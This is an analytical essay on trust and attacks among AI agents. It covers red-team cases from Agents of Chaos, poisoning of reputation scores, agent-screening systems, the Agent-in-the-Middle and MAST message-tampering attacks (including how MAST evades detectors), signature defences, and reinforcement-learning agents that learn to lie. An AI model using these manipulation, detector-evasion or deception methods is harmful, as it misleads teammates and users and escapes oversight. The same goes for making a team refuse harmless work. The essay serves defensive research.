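The project page for *Agents of Chaos* argues that no improvement in models will stop an agent from trusting a document it fetches from an address a user controls. This seems too pessimistic. An agent could save a copy of the rules its owner approved and treat any later change as a proposal, but the rules could then change only as fast as the owner reviewed each proposal.

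Requiring approval for everything agents learn from each other would interfere more with useful cooperation. In another case, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. The website hosting them blocked Mira's first attempts with a test meant to keep out bots. Mira reported this, and Doug suggested an alternative link, which worked. Ash shared the constitution with Jarvis in much the same way.

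### Asking the account under suspicion

The case of Doug and Mira comes closest to a pure attack on trust. Gabriele Sarti, one of the researchers, emailed both agents from a personal address and claimed to be Andy, their owner. The email falsely said that an impostor had used stolen credentials to take over Andy's email and Discord accounts. It asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy" until the real one had recovered the accounts. If the agents had complied, this one message would have made them stop working with their real owner.

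Both agents refused at once. Mira pointed out that the email combined urgency, an appeal to authority and a request to distrust established contacts, which are typical of social engineering, the manipulation of people or agents into giving up access or information. The agents then asked for confirmation on Discord. Someone replied from Andy's account, "I am still me, your creator", and both agents treated this as proof. When they discussed the email with each other, one remarked that the other had "caught it too — good redundancy".

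But any competent thief using Andy's account would say "it's me", just as Andy certainly would, so the reply doesn't change the odds that someone has stolen the account. If one such warning in 20 is true, those odds are 1 to 19 both before and after the reply.

The agents would have learned more by calling a phone number that Andy had given them earlier. Suppose they would get a reassuring answer 95% of the time if the accounts are safe, but only 5% of the time if someone has stolen them. A reassuring answer would then multiply the odds of theft by 0.05/0.95, bringing them down to 1 to 361.

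Doug and Mira's agreement added little evidence, because both agents relied on the same Discord account. If that account misled one of them, it would mislead the other too. In Microsoft's test, an attacker had to invent auditors to make one source look like several. Doug and Mira were honest, but they mistook one source for two even though no one had invented extra sources.

If the warning had been true, the same behaviour would have protected the thief. Andy, locked out of both accounts, would have had to write from an unfamiliar address. Doug and Mira would have dismissed the email as social engineering and written to the stolen account to check, and the thief would have reassured them. They would have kept obeying the thief and treated their real owner as the impostor. More urgent emails from Andy would have looked even more like an attack.

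Andy also could not easily have won back their trust. When Sarti offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The objection is sensible, since an attacker can fake a photograph or find out personal details, but it leaves an owner who really is locked out with no way to prove it. Storing the owner's user ID, which would have protected Ash, would not help here, because a thief who controlled the account would have the right ID.

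The project page for *Agents of Chaos* counts this case among the agents' successes because they reached the right outcome, but the report calls their confidence unjustified. Both judgments are reasonable. Ignoring an unverified email from an unfamiliar address is a good default, and the agents would have been just as safe if they had stopped there, but they mistakenly believed that they had tested the claim.

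A real test would have needed a contact outside the accounts in question, such as a colleague whom Andy had named in advance. The researchers note that agents often have no such contact. While waiting for an answer, the agents could have carried on with routine work but held off on anything irreversible, no matter who asked for it. But an attacker could then delay the owner's most important instructions with a single email.

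### A warning from one agent to another

On the same day, one agent's warning worked better. Shapira had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. Andy later sent both agents a routine reminder to check their email, and they then posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them. Each conversation had begun with ordinary research questions, moved on to a request for a list of files and ended with a request to move some. Mira asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug, then decided to stop complying with Shapira's requests about files.

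This warning contained new evidence, unlike the agents' agreement about Sarti's email. Mira had seen only its own conversation with Shapira, and Doug's account showed a pattern. Mira could also compare the account with its own records. Mira's response matched the risk, since it decided to refuse one kind of request without cutting Shapira off altogether.

The change may not have lasted. Mira called it a "lesson learned", but the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files. If Mira never saved the policy, it might well have complied again in a later session, just as Ash's suspicion disappeared in the new channel. The researchers also question whether agents should have this much influence over each other's policies, and whether they should have to tell their owners or get approval before making such changes.

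Shapira found the exchange encouraging but also saw a risk, because agents that act on each other's warnings about people might also act on false ones. This prompted the later experiment with "Haman Harasha". The two cases do not test quite the same thing, because Doug gave its warning unprompted and supported it with details that Mira could check. Ash sent its warning on the orders of someone impersonating its owner, and the recipients had nothing to check it against.

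### What OpenClaw's security advice would have changed

The experiment did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw's developers wrote it for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and they warn that the software does not protect users who share an agent from one another. They recommend separate installations and credentials for people who may be hostile to each other. The revised version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that the setup ignored these recommendations, particularly the advice not to give untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord.

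Following the advice would have prevented some of the attacks. A stranger who could not reach Ash on Discord could not have posed as Chris there or proposed a constitution. But Sarti's attack came by email, and an assistant that reads its owner's email will receive messages from strangers even if it has only one operator. OpenClaw's later guidance also allows a team to share an installation if its members trust each other, but that trust would not protect them if an attacker took over a member's account.

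Following the advice also limits what an agent can do. A personal assistant that manages one person's calendar may lose little by ignoring outsiders, but a purchasing agent that deals only with people its operator already trusts cannot negotiate with a new supplier.

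## Poisoned reputation scores

In a reputation system, parties rate each other after a transaction, and the ratings are combined into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with a party in future (Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, 2007). A purchasing agent can use the score to assess a supplier it has never dealt with. The score also gives everyone a reason to behave well, because a party that cheats one partner loses business with the rest. But an attacker who can influence the score can cut an honest agent off from partners that the attacker has never contacted.

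### From reports to a decision

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that researchers still use as a baseline. An agent with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones gets the score

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score estimates the chance that the agent will behave well next time. Before any reports arrive, the method treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each report makes some of these values more likely and others less, and the score is the average of all the values, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives the same result as starting every agent with one good report and one bad one, then taking the fraction of reports that are good. An unknown agent therefore scores 0.5, and a single good report raises its score only to 0.67. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

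An agent needs a cut-off to act on the score. Suppose a buyer gains 3 from an honest sale and loses 7 on a dishonest one. If *p* is the chance that the seller is honest, the buyer breaks even when 3*p* = 7(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7. The buyer should deal only with sellers that score at least 0.7.

### Ten false complaints

An honest seller might have 18 good reports and 2 bad ones. An attacker could bad-mouth it by creating ten fake buyers that each file a complaint.

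| Seller's record | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After ten fake complaints | 18 | 12 | 0.59 |
| Same complaints, each counted as one tenth | 18 | 3 | 0.83 |

The complaints push the seller's score below 0.7, so the buyer chooses another seller. Six complaints would have been enough. With this cut-off, it takes about 2.3 good reports to offset one bad one, so destroying a reputation takes fewer reports than building it. A stricter buyer makes the attack easier, because at a cut-off of 0.9 each bad report cancels nine good ones.

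The damage can also last. The seller needs 12 more good reports to get back to 0.7, but it can't earn them while buyers refuse to deal with it.

A common defence is to give less weight to reports from newcomers. If each of their complaints counts as one tenth of a complaint, the ten fakes add up to one and the seller's score returns to 0.83. The attacker now needs 52 fake buyers instead of six, which is an obstacle only if creating fake buyers takes money or effort.

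Now suppose a seller with the same record really has started cheating, and ten honest newcomers report it. Its score is also 0.83, so the rule protects the cheat as well as it protected the honest seller. A cheat that knows the rule will therefore target newcomers.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each report by the reporter's own reputation. Under their formula, a complaint counts as 0.73 of a complaint if the reporter has eight good reports and no bad ones, 0.25 if the reporter has a single good report, and zero if the reporter is a newcomer. An attacker can defeat this by running a few accounts honestly for a while, because an account that trades honestly can still file false reports. The method also assumes that reports are independent, which is false when ten accounts have the same owner.

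A marketplace could instead accept reports only from buyers who completed a purchase, and give more weight to reports about large purchases, as Jøsang and Ismail also propose. Smearing a seller would then cost money. But the marketplace would ignore reports from buyers who spotted a fraud in time and pulled out. An agent can avoid false reports entirely by relying only on records of its own dealings, but it has no such records for a new partner.

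### False praise and late betrayal

In ballot-stuffing, an attacker files false good reports to raise its own score or an ally's. A cheat with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, and 18 invented good reports would lift it to 0.7. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on the auction site eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

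A site can discount praise exchanged within a small group, but honest firms that trade mostly with one another produce the same pattern, so their scores fall too.

The men had also made some honest sales first. Building a good record and then betraying someone when the stakes are high is another way to exploit a score. Under the beta formula, an agent with 100 good reports and no bad ones can cheat 42 buyers and still score above 0.7. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to reduce the weight of old reports as new ones arrive. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the third betrayal takes the agent below 0.7. But an attacker could then do the same to an honest agent with 100 good reports by filing three fake complaints instead of 43.

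Fear of a bad report in return can also keep honest users quiet. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite findings that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings were closely correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. To discourage retaliation, a site could hide each rating until both sides have filed one, but this would delay warnings.

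### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A participant with a bad record can also drop its name and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. The cheat that scored 0.25 returns with a score of 0.5 and needs only two good reports to pass the cut-off. The honest victim of the smear needs 12 good reports under its old name, so it would also recover faster under a new one, but other agents could not then tell it from a cheat.

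When new identities are easy to create, an attacker can also use them to pose as the fake buyers. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the standard reference on how such identities make Sybil attacks possible where there is no central authority.

The obvious defence is to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick show that this distrust is nearly unavoidable in a community whose members can change names freely. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In each period some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

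If nobody can change names, a mild rule is enough to deter cheating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect once against anyone who broke it. A cheater gains 1 in the current round (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next (−1 instead of 1), so cheating has no expected benefit if the player has at least a 50% chance of still being there for the next round.

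The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can collect its payoff of 2, take a new name and meet the next partner as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone defects. In theory this threat makes everyone cooperate, but a single malicious act would end all cooperation, and Friedman and Resnick remark that somebody would surely commit one for fun.

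A sturdier convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". An established player defects against a newcomer, and the newcomer cooperates anyway. A cheat that keeps changing its name has to take this loss each time, which wipes out its gain from cheating. Honest newcomers lose out too, and each such pair earns a total of only 1 when it could have earned 2.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population if names are free and a small share of players are malicious or occasionally make mistakes. Their proof is for a model in which players meet at random, but the reasoning also applies to the seller example. A buyer with a cut-off of 0.7 turns away every newcomer, because they all score 0.5. To make its first sale, a new seller would have to cut its price by 2, so that the buyer has an even chance of gaining or losing 5.

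In one of their cases, the same thing happened to people. A supposed 15-year-old called Kim spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, some parents stopped posting, and members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove who they were. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to let a community trust newcomers. One is an entry fee, which makes new names costly but excludes honest people who would gain little from joining. The other is a certificate that gives each person exactly one name in each community without revealing who they are. Somebody still has to check that nobody gets a second name, which Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed doing at "pseudonym parties" that people attend in person.

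AI agents complicate this solution, because one person may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. If they all share their owner's name, a smear against one damages the rest. If each has its own name, the owner can use every one of them as a false witness.

### MiniRep: a score without peer reports

Reputation systems for AI agents are already appearing. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry for posting and looking up feedback on agents. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the feedback in such registries is rarely based on verifiable interactions, so false complaints and false praise should both work there.

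Their own system, MiniRep, which they presented in September 2026, can compare agents' work directly instead of asking them to rate each other, because all the agents do the same task. It is designed for multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may discuss it, and then have their answers combined into one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a problem about the centre of a circle. Seven agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious ones give (3, 1). If votes are weighted by reputation and the malicious agents have built up enough of it, the wrong answer wins.

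MiniRep evaluates each new answer before counting it. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and this estimate usually makes up three quarters of a quality score. The rest comes mainly from how well the answer agrees with the others. A second small model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees. MiniRep combines these results with each agent's past record, picks seven of ten agents and takes a weighted vote. It updates the records only after the vote.

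MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. Three such agents with equal records together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one. This reduces the influence an attacker can gain by making many copies of one agent, but also that of honest agents that share a popular model.

Zhang and colleagues chose seven attacks, drawing partly on a 2009 survey by Kevin Hoffman, David Zage and Cristina Nita-Rotaru of attacks on reputation systems. Three of the ten agents were malicious. In some tests they coordinated on a wrong answer, sometimes with different explanations for it. In others they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking, or slipped a small error into an otherwise honest answer. The researchers ran each attack with different mixes of models and different agents compromised, for a total of 112 attack conditions for each set of 100 tasks.

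The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for an equal vote, the beta formula and MiniRep.

| Method | Maths, no attack | Maths, attack | Programming, no attack | Programming, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Beta formula | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 |

MiniRep did best under attack in both maths and programming. In maths, it beat all seven rival methods in 84 of the 112 conditions. In programming, it led EigenTrust, a reputation method from 2003, by only 0.23 points. On a third task, labelling the emotions in short texts, it led on exact matches but scored slightly below the beta formula when partly correct answers received credit.

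The beta formula held up surprisingly well. It lost less than one point to the attacks in maths, while MiniRep started higher but lost almost five. In these tests, the formula's reports came from MiniRep's small checking model, so attackers could not file false ones. Much of the protection may therefore come from having a reliable source of reports, regardless of how the system combines them.

Both methods also coped with agents that turned malicious late. In one programming test, three agents running on top-ranked models behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked in every later one. An equal vote got 45% of the tasks right, compared with 75% for the beta formula and 81% for MiniRep.

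All these attacks aimed to produce wrong answers. An attacker in MiniRep cannot directly lower an honest agent's score, because agents cannot file complaints, but it may be able to do so indirectly. An agent's score depends partly on its agreement with others, so malicious agents that back the same wrong answer can make an honest agent look like the outlier, especially on hard questions where the honest agents disagree. Zhang and colleagues do not report how far this lowered honest agents' scores.

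Under the five attacks it had been trained for, MiniRep flagged 34.8% of the attacking answers in maths as suspicious, and 9.4% of the rest. In programming the figures were 9.1% and 5.0%. If three of ten agents attack a programming task, those rates imply an average of 0.27 flags on attacking answers and 0.35 on innocent ones, so more than half the flags would fall on innocent answers. The group still did well on programming, probably because every method in the comparison also ran the candidate programs on the examples in the task. Good final answers therefore don't prove that the system treated each agent fairly.

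A flag cuts an agent's weight on that task to almost nothing and keeps it low for at least the next three tasks. The record of recent quality also falls faster than it rises, so after one poor answer, an agent needs about nine answers of its usual quality to recover half of what it lost. But agents in MiniRep keep answering even when their votes don't count, so a wrongly flagged agent can recover, unlike the smeared seller.

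The tests leave out two of the classical attacks. MiniRep assumes that agents keep the same identity, which rules out whitewashing, and that the model each one runs on is known. An attacker with fake agents on several models would largely escape the limit on copies. The agents also answered without discussion, so the results cover the final vote but not attempts to persuade other agents.

### SentinelNet: a private blacklist

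*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected agent its own judge, a small language model trained on more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated attacks. The judge scores all the messages in every round of a debate, and the protected agent then ignores the agents whose messages scored lowest for the rest of the debate.

In tests with five honest and three malicious agents, this raised the group's accuracy under one persuasion attack from 70% to 90% by the third round. In their summary, Feng and Pan report close to 100% detection within two rounds, but in their detailed results the system classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the honest ones.

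Some of these errors follow from the design, which always removes the lowest scorers. Even a debate among eight honest agents would put at least one of them on the blacklist. An attacker cannot file a complaint, but it can get an honest agent blacklisted by writing messages that the judge ranks higher. Feng and Pan argue that copying a good style would not be enough, because the judge has learned to assess whether a message is correct. But an honest agent that makes a mistake would still risk being blacklisted.

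Each agent keeps its own blacklist, so a mistaken suspicion doesn't spread to the others the way the accusation on Microsoft's forum did. But justified suspicions don't spread either, so every agent has to discover the attacker for itself.

### A-Trust: blaming the sender for altered messages

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that examines a language model's "attention heads" as it reads a message. Attention heads are components that determine how much weight the model gives to each part of a text. He and colleagues found that messages with different faults produce different patterns of attention. They trained simple classifiers to recognise six faults from these patterns: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing.

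In the main tests, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. It was weakest at judging factual accuracy. In a separate test, its classifier for factual errors flagged a third of the messages that contained none, so He and colleagues added a web search for doubtful cases. Without such a check, an agent that reports something true but new to the model could easily appear dishonest.

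The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 tasks. This rule found every malicious agent in the tests and removed no honest agent when there was no attack.

But one of the attacks raises a doubt about that success. The attacker intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them to make the group refuse its task. The record counts the altered messages against the agent whose name they carry, even though that agent may be honest. In a test on a team of software agents, He and colleagues themselves call this agent the "victim". They count its detection as a success, but the attacker would have got an honest agent expelled. Of the three systems, A-Trust therefore gives an attacker the clearest way to ruin an honest agent's standing. With digital signatures, the system could discard an altered message instead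 of blaming the supposed sender.

The 80% limit gives honest agents some protection. If A-Trust flags 85% of malicious messages and 8% of honest ones, an attacker on the channel would have to rewrite about 94% of an honest agent's messages to get it removed. But the limit also protects a malicious agent that sends honest messages half the time, because only about 47% of its messages would be flagged. Lowering the limit to 40% would catch that agent, but the attacker on the channel would need to rewrite only about 42% of an honest agent's messages to get it removed.

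## Messages altered or falsified inside agent teams

When a team's log contains a false message, either someone on the channel changed it after an honest agent sent it or the sender lied. The text can be identical in both cases, but the right response differs. If the channel is at fault, the team should secure it and go on trusting the sender. Securing the channel doesn't stop a sender from lying, so the team has to discount what a lying sender says. A team that confuses the two cases either keeps trusting a liar or punishes an honest member, as A-Trust did when it expelled the agent whose messages an attacker had rewritten.

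### Agent-in-the-Middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-in-the-Middle, a communication-channel attack that later studies use as a benchmark. The attacker controls only the messages going to one agent, the victim. It can't change the victim's instructions or model, or interfere with messages between the other agents. It knows the team's task, but not which agents talk to each other or which models they run on.

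The attacker's own language model reads the messages meant for the victim, evaluates how far its previous instructions have advanced the attacker's goal, and writes new instructions that suit the victim's role. The victim then replies to its teammates under its own name, so the reply looks to them like an ordinary change of position.

He and colleagues tested attacks with two goals on teams running on GPT-4o. The first was to make the team produce a specific bad output. On multiple-choice questions, this was an answer four letters later in the alphabet (F instead of B, for example), and on programming tasks it was an extra function that scans the user's file names. The second was to make the team refuse the task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against teams built with AutoGen, a toolkit for multi-agent systems.

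| Team structure | Biology: wrong answer | Biology: refusal | Programming: harmful function | Programming: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (each agent passes work to the next) | 93.1 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 86.5 |
| Tree (pairs report to a parent) | 40.7 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 83.9 |
| Complete (everyone talks to everyone) | 43.9 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Random links | 51.5 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 84.9 |

In a chain, the agents after the victim learn about earlier work only through the victim, so its errors pass directly to them. In a group discussion, other agents can object, but only if they notice something wrong. They can easily spot an answer of F to a question with options A to D, but not an extra function in a working program.

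The victim's place in the conversation also mattered. In the complete group, wrong answers in biology rose from 44% to 95% when the attacker targeted the last of three speakers instead of the second. In the tree, they rose from 41% to 67% when it targeted a parent instead of a child. An attacker that can choose its victim will therefore target the agent that speaks last or sums up.

A later replication casts doubt on any general ranking of structures. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it on newer models. On programming tasks, it succeeded every time against teams built with AutoGen, whatever their structure. With another toolkit, Camel, success on multiple-choice questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on the structure, but the structures did not rank in a consistent order.

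Fixed job descriptions may help more. He and colleagues also attacked two systems whose agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever employee it targeted. In ChatDev it never succeeded through the chief executive or the product chief, but succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the technology chief or the programmer. ChatDev specifies what each phase of the work must produce, so an executive in an early phase has little chance to slip code into the product. This protection doesn't require any agent to doubt another, though it presumably also stops an executive from contributing a good idea outside its phase.

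### Making a team refuse its task

The refusal variant comes closest to an attack on trust. The attacker persuades the victim that a harmless question is risky, and the victim passes this claim on as its own. The team then doesn't answer the question, even though every member is honest and able to answer it.

In the figures from He and colleagues, refusal was the easier goal only on exam questions, although they describe it as easier on all tasks. On exam questions it succeeded more often than the wrong answer in all 16 comparisons, with success rates between 71% and 99%. On programming tasks it succeeded less often than the harmful function in 15 of 16. One reason may be that an agent can accept the extra function and still solve the problem, but has to give up a correct answer to accept an F.

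Here the agents lose confidence in the task, not directly in each other. But to a partner outside the team, the result may look much like a broken promise. If a supplier's agents suddenly decline a routine order, the buyer can't tell that someone else caused it.

### Smaller changes over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle is fairly conspicuous because a message that should contain biology instead contains an argument against answering. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a less conspicuous method called MAST. It spreads the change over several rounds of conversation, leaving some rounds unaltered, so that no single message departs far from the original.

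This takes planning, which the researchers trained a small language model to do. They had the model propose several next steps against a simulated team, estimated how much damage each would do, and explored the promising ones further. They then trained it to prefer the better step in each pair. On complex team tasks, the model's attacks succeeded 32% of the time before training and 90% after.

Another part of the method rewrites the message in its original tone and format, and accepts a new version only if it scores above fixed thresholds on two measures of similarity to the original.

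Yan and colleagues used a separate language model to check every message for tampering, based on whether it fitted its apparent sender, was relevant to the task and contained anything malicious. MAST scored 68% to 83% on avoiding detection. Agent-in-the-Middle scored 30% to 49% when the goal was a specific output and 12% to 32% when the goal was a refusal. MAST also had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and structure, ranging from 72% to 95%.

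The success rates are not quite comparable, though. MAST chooses its own goal for each task, so it can pick an easy one, and the researchers count an attack as successful if that goal shows up in the team's final output. The detection scores are better evidence of progress, but they come from a single inspector running on Llama 3.1 70B, an old model by now.

The inspector looks for messages that seem out of character, and MAST rewrites messages so that they stay in character. This also affects trust, because the better the attack works, the more convincingly the altered message appears to come from its supposed author.

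### How the honest sender gets the blame

Suppose a testing agent reports that two tests have failed and the new version should wait. An attacker changes the message to "all tests passed." The release agent publishes the software, and it breaks. When the release agent looks for the cause, it finds a false report in the log under the tester's name.

Suppose the release agent initially assigns a 5% probability to the tester being careless, and that a careless tester files a false report half the time while a careful one does so 2% of the time. A false report then multiplies the odds of carelessness by 25 (0.5/0.02), raising the probability from 5% to 57%. If the release agent dismisses any tester whose probability of carelessness is above 50%, one altered message is enough to get the tester dismissed.

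The calculation assumes that the tester wrote the report. If the release agent knew that attackers falsify one report in ten on this channel, it would expect false reports under a careful tester's name too, in about 12% of cases. The probability of carelessness would then rise only to 20%. That is fairer to an honest tester, but it also lets a careless one blame the channel for its mistakes. If the tester protests that it reported two failures, the release agent can't tell from this alone whether it is honest, because a careless tester could say the same.

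Agent-in-the-Middle can make two honest agents look suspect at once. The victim sends its teammates bad work, which gives them reason to distrust it. If the victim traces its error to a message that seemed to come from a teammate, it has reason to distrust that teammate.

### What a signature settles

A digital signature removes much of this ambiguity. The sender keeps a secret number, called a private key, and gives everyone a matching public key. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If an attacker changes a single character of the message, the check fails, and the attacker can't make a valid new signature without the private key.

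The release agent would therefore have rejected the altered report before acting on it. A signature also protects the tester's reputation, because nobody can pass off a message as the tester's without its key. The release agent can also use the signature to prove to others what the tester said, which helps a group reach agreement when some members lie.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication. Agents often infer identity from the conversation instead, much as Ash did when it mistook a stranger for its owner. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Agent2Agent protocol lets developers sign agent cards but defines no such protection for the messages themselves.

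Ordinary web encryption also leaves messages open to tampering, because it protects them only between two computers. Agents in different organisations often communicate through a gateway that decrypts each message before sending it on, so whoever controls the gateway can alter the text. Signatures that stay with a message from sender to receiver would expose such changes, but Lun and colleagues consider them a burden, because every agent then has a private key that someone must issue, store and replace, and agents are prone to leaking information.

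Their alternative, MIRROR, needs no keys. The sender transmits the same message over several routes, and the receiver accepts the version that arrives over more than half of them. In tests with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled two or fewer. The routes must be separate, because an attacker who takes over a provider controls every route through it. The tests ran over one shared system, so they don't show how often real routes would fail independently.

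Misplaced distrust can also affect MIRROR, which stops using routes that disagree with the majority or deliver too late. An attacker who can neither read nor change the messages on an honest route may still be able to slow it down until MIRROR drops it. By repeating this, the attacker could come to control a majority of the remaining routes. Lun and colleagues suggest dropping a route only if it delivers the same wrong version as another route, but they have not tested this rule.

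A team could instead have a language model screen each message for signs of manipulation. In the same study, this stopped nearly all attacks on AutoGen and Camel teams. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, but 10% to 44% of them in Camel, depending on the task. In a MetaGPT team, it also required 35 times as much text processing as running the team without a defence.

### What a signature leaves open

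A valid signature doesn't prove that a message is true or that no attacker has taken over the sender. *PCM* (a 2026 proposal for "proof-carrying messages") notes that the signature identifies the sender but doesn't resolve the doubt about the sender's claims. If one agent accepts a false claim, every later agent in the chain may build on it.

Chen and colleagues measured the benefit and the limit of checking an agent team's final decision against a signed list of requirements. In their experiment, one agent reads a user's request and lists its requirements, two others propose settings, and a fourth makes the final decision. Each requirement pairs an exact quotation from the request with a rule that a program can check. The program signs the list, then tests the final decision against it.

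With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this defense cut the share of decisions that broke a requirement under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. Part of the gain came from checking the decision, so the researchers isolated the effect of the signature by comparing signed and unsigned lists when an attacker rewrote them on the way. With unsigned lists, 79% of decisions were bad, and with signed lists, none were.

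They then planted one malicious line where it would affect the list before the program signed it. The share of bad decisions rose from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b. In every bad decision made under attack, the list was already wrong when the program signed it, and the signature made it look official to the agents that received it.

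An extra check before signing blocked all these attacks, but it also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of harmless requests with the three models. The share of requests that the team completed correctly fell less, by 8 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 3 with gpt-oss-20b and none with gemma-4-12b, presumably because many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. But the researchers built the check's word lists from the same attacks it was tested on, so a new attack would probably get through more often.

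Signatures can also stop honest agents from cooperating. If an intermediary shortens a long message to save space, the signature no longer matches and the receiver stops. The receiver should treat such a message as missing and not blame the sender, since anyone on the channel could have damaged it.

Some designs go beyond signing. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 proposal from the telecoms company Orange, combines signatures with identity credentials and monitoring of what agents do. *PCM* attaches records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to, and the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. Separating "unproven" from "failed" lets an agent still act on an unproven claim when little is at stake. Under a simple pass-or-fail rule, the receiver would treat an honest partner without records like a liar.

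### Agents that learn to lie

Experiments in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn together by trial, error and reward, show how a team member can come to lie under its own name. The agents' messages are usually lists of numbers whose meaning develops during training. An agent trusts a message only in the sense that its actions depend on what it receives.

An early example is by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved around a grid and could send messages to others nearby. The researchers used three tasks:

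- In coverage, six agents each earned a point for entering a cell that no agent had visited.
- In split coverage, the six started in the left half of the map, and only cells in the right half counted.
- In path planning, 16 agents each had to reach their own goal in a cramped warehouse, where no two could occupy the same cell. Each earned a point for every step it spent at its goal.

The researchers first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with an agent trained only to increase its own reward, while keeping the others' behaviour fixed. This training did not directly reward lying or harming others. Finally, they trained the rest of the team further. The table shows the average score per agent.

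| Task | Cooperative team | Others, selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent, sends messages | Selfish agent, silent | Others after retraining | Selfish agent after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 45.5 | 60.8 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 27.6 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

The selfish agent scored 128%, 229% and 112% higher on the three tasks when it could send messages. The researchers trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what each sender had observed. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false information about which cells the agent had covered or where its goal was. Teammates misinformed about covered cells search in the wrong places and leave more points for the selfish agent.

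The lying depended on competition. When the researchers divided the map and put the selfish agent in one half and its teammates in the other, its messages did not affect the scores. Where a designer can divide up resources in advance, doing so may prevent lies without making any agent more suspicious.

### What learned disbelief costs

After retraining, the other agents recovered most of what they had lost. The lying agent ended up earning less than it had when it could send no messages.

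The retrained agents seem to have learned to discount the liar's messages while still using each other's, although scores varied a good deal between runs. In split coverage they scored 50.8, while a cooperative team without communication scored 38.9. In path planning the figures were 27.1 and 22.4. In ordinary coverage, where communication helped little to begin with, the scores don't show whether the agents still used each other's messages.

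Blumenkamp and Prorok also ran the retrained team with the liar's messages switched off, but the silent liar still occupied a place in the team, so this test doesn't show whether the disbelief harms the team once the liar is gone. A better test would replace the liar with an honest agent and see whether the others used its messages.

Without any communication, the cooperative team in their experiments scored 6% less in coverage, 26% less in split coverage and 23% less in path planning. A team that came to ignore all messages might lose about that much, and a team that ignored one honest newcomer would probably lose less.

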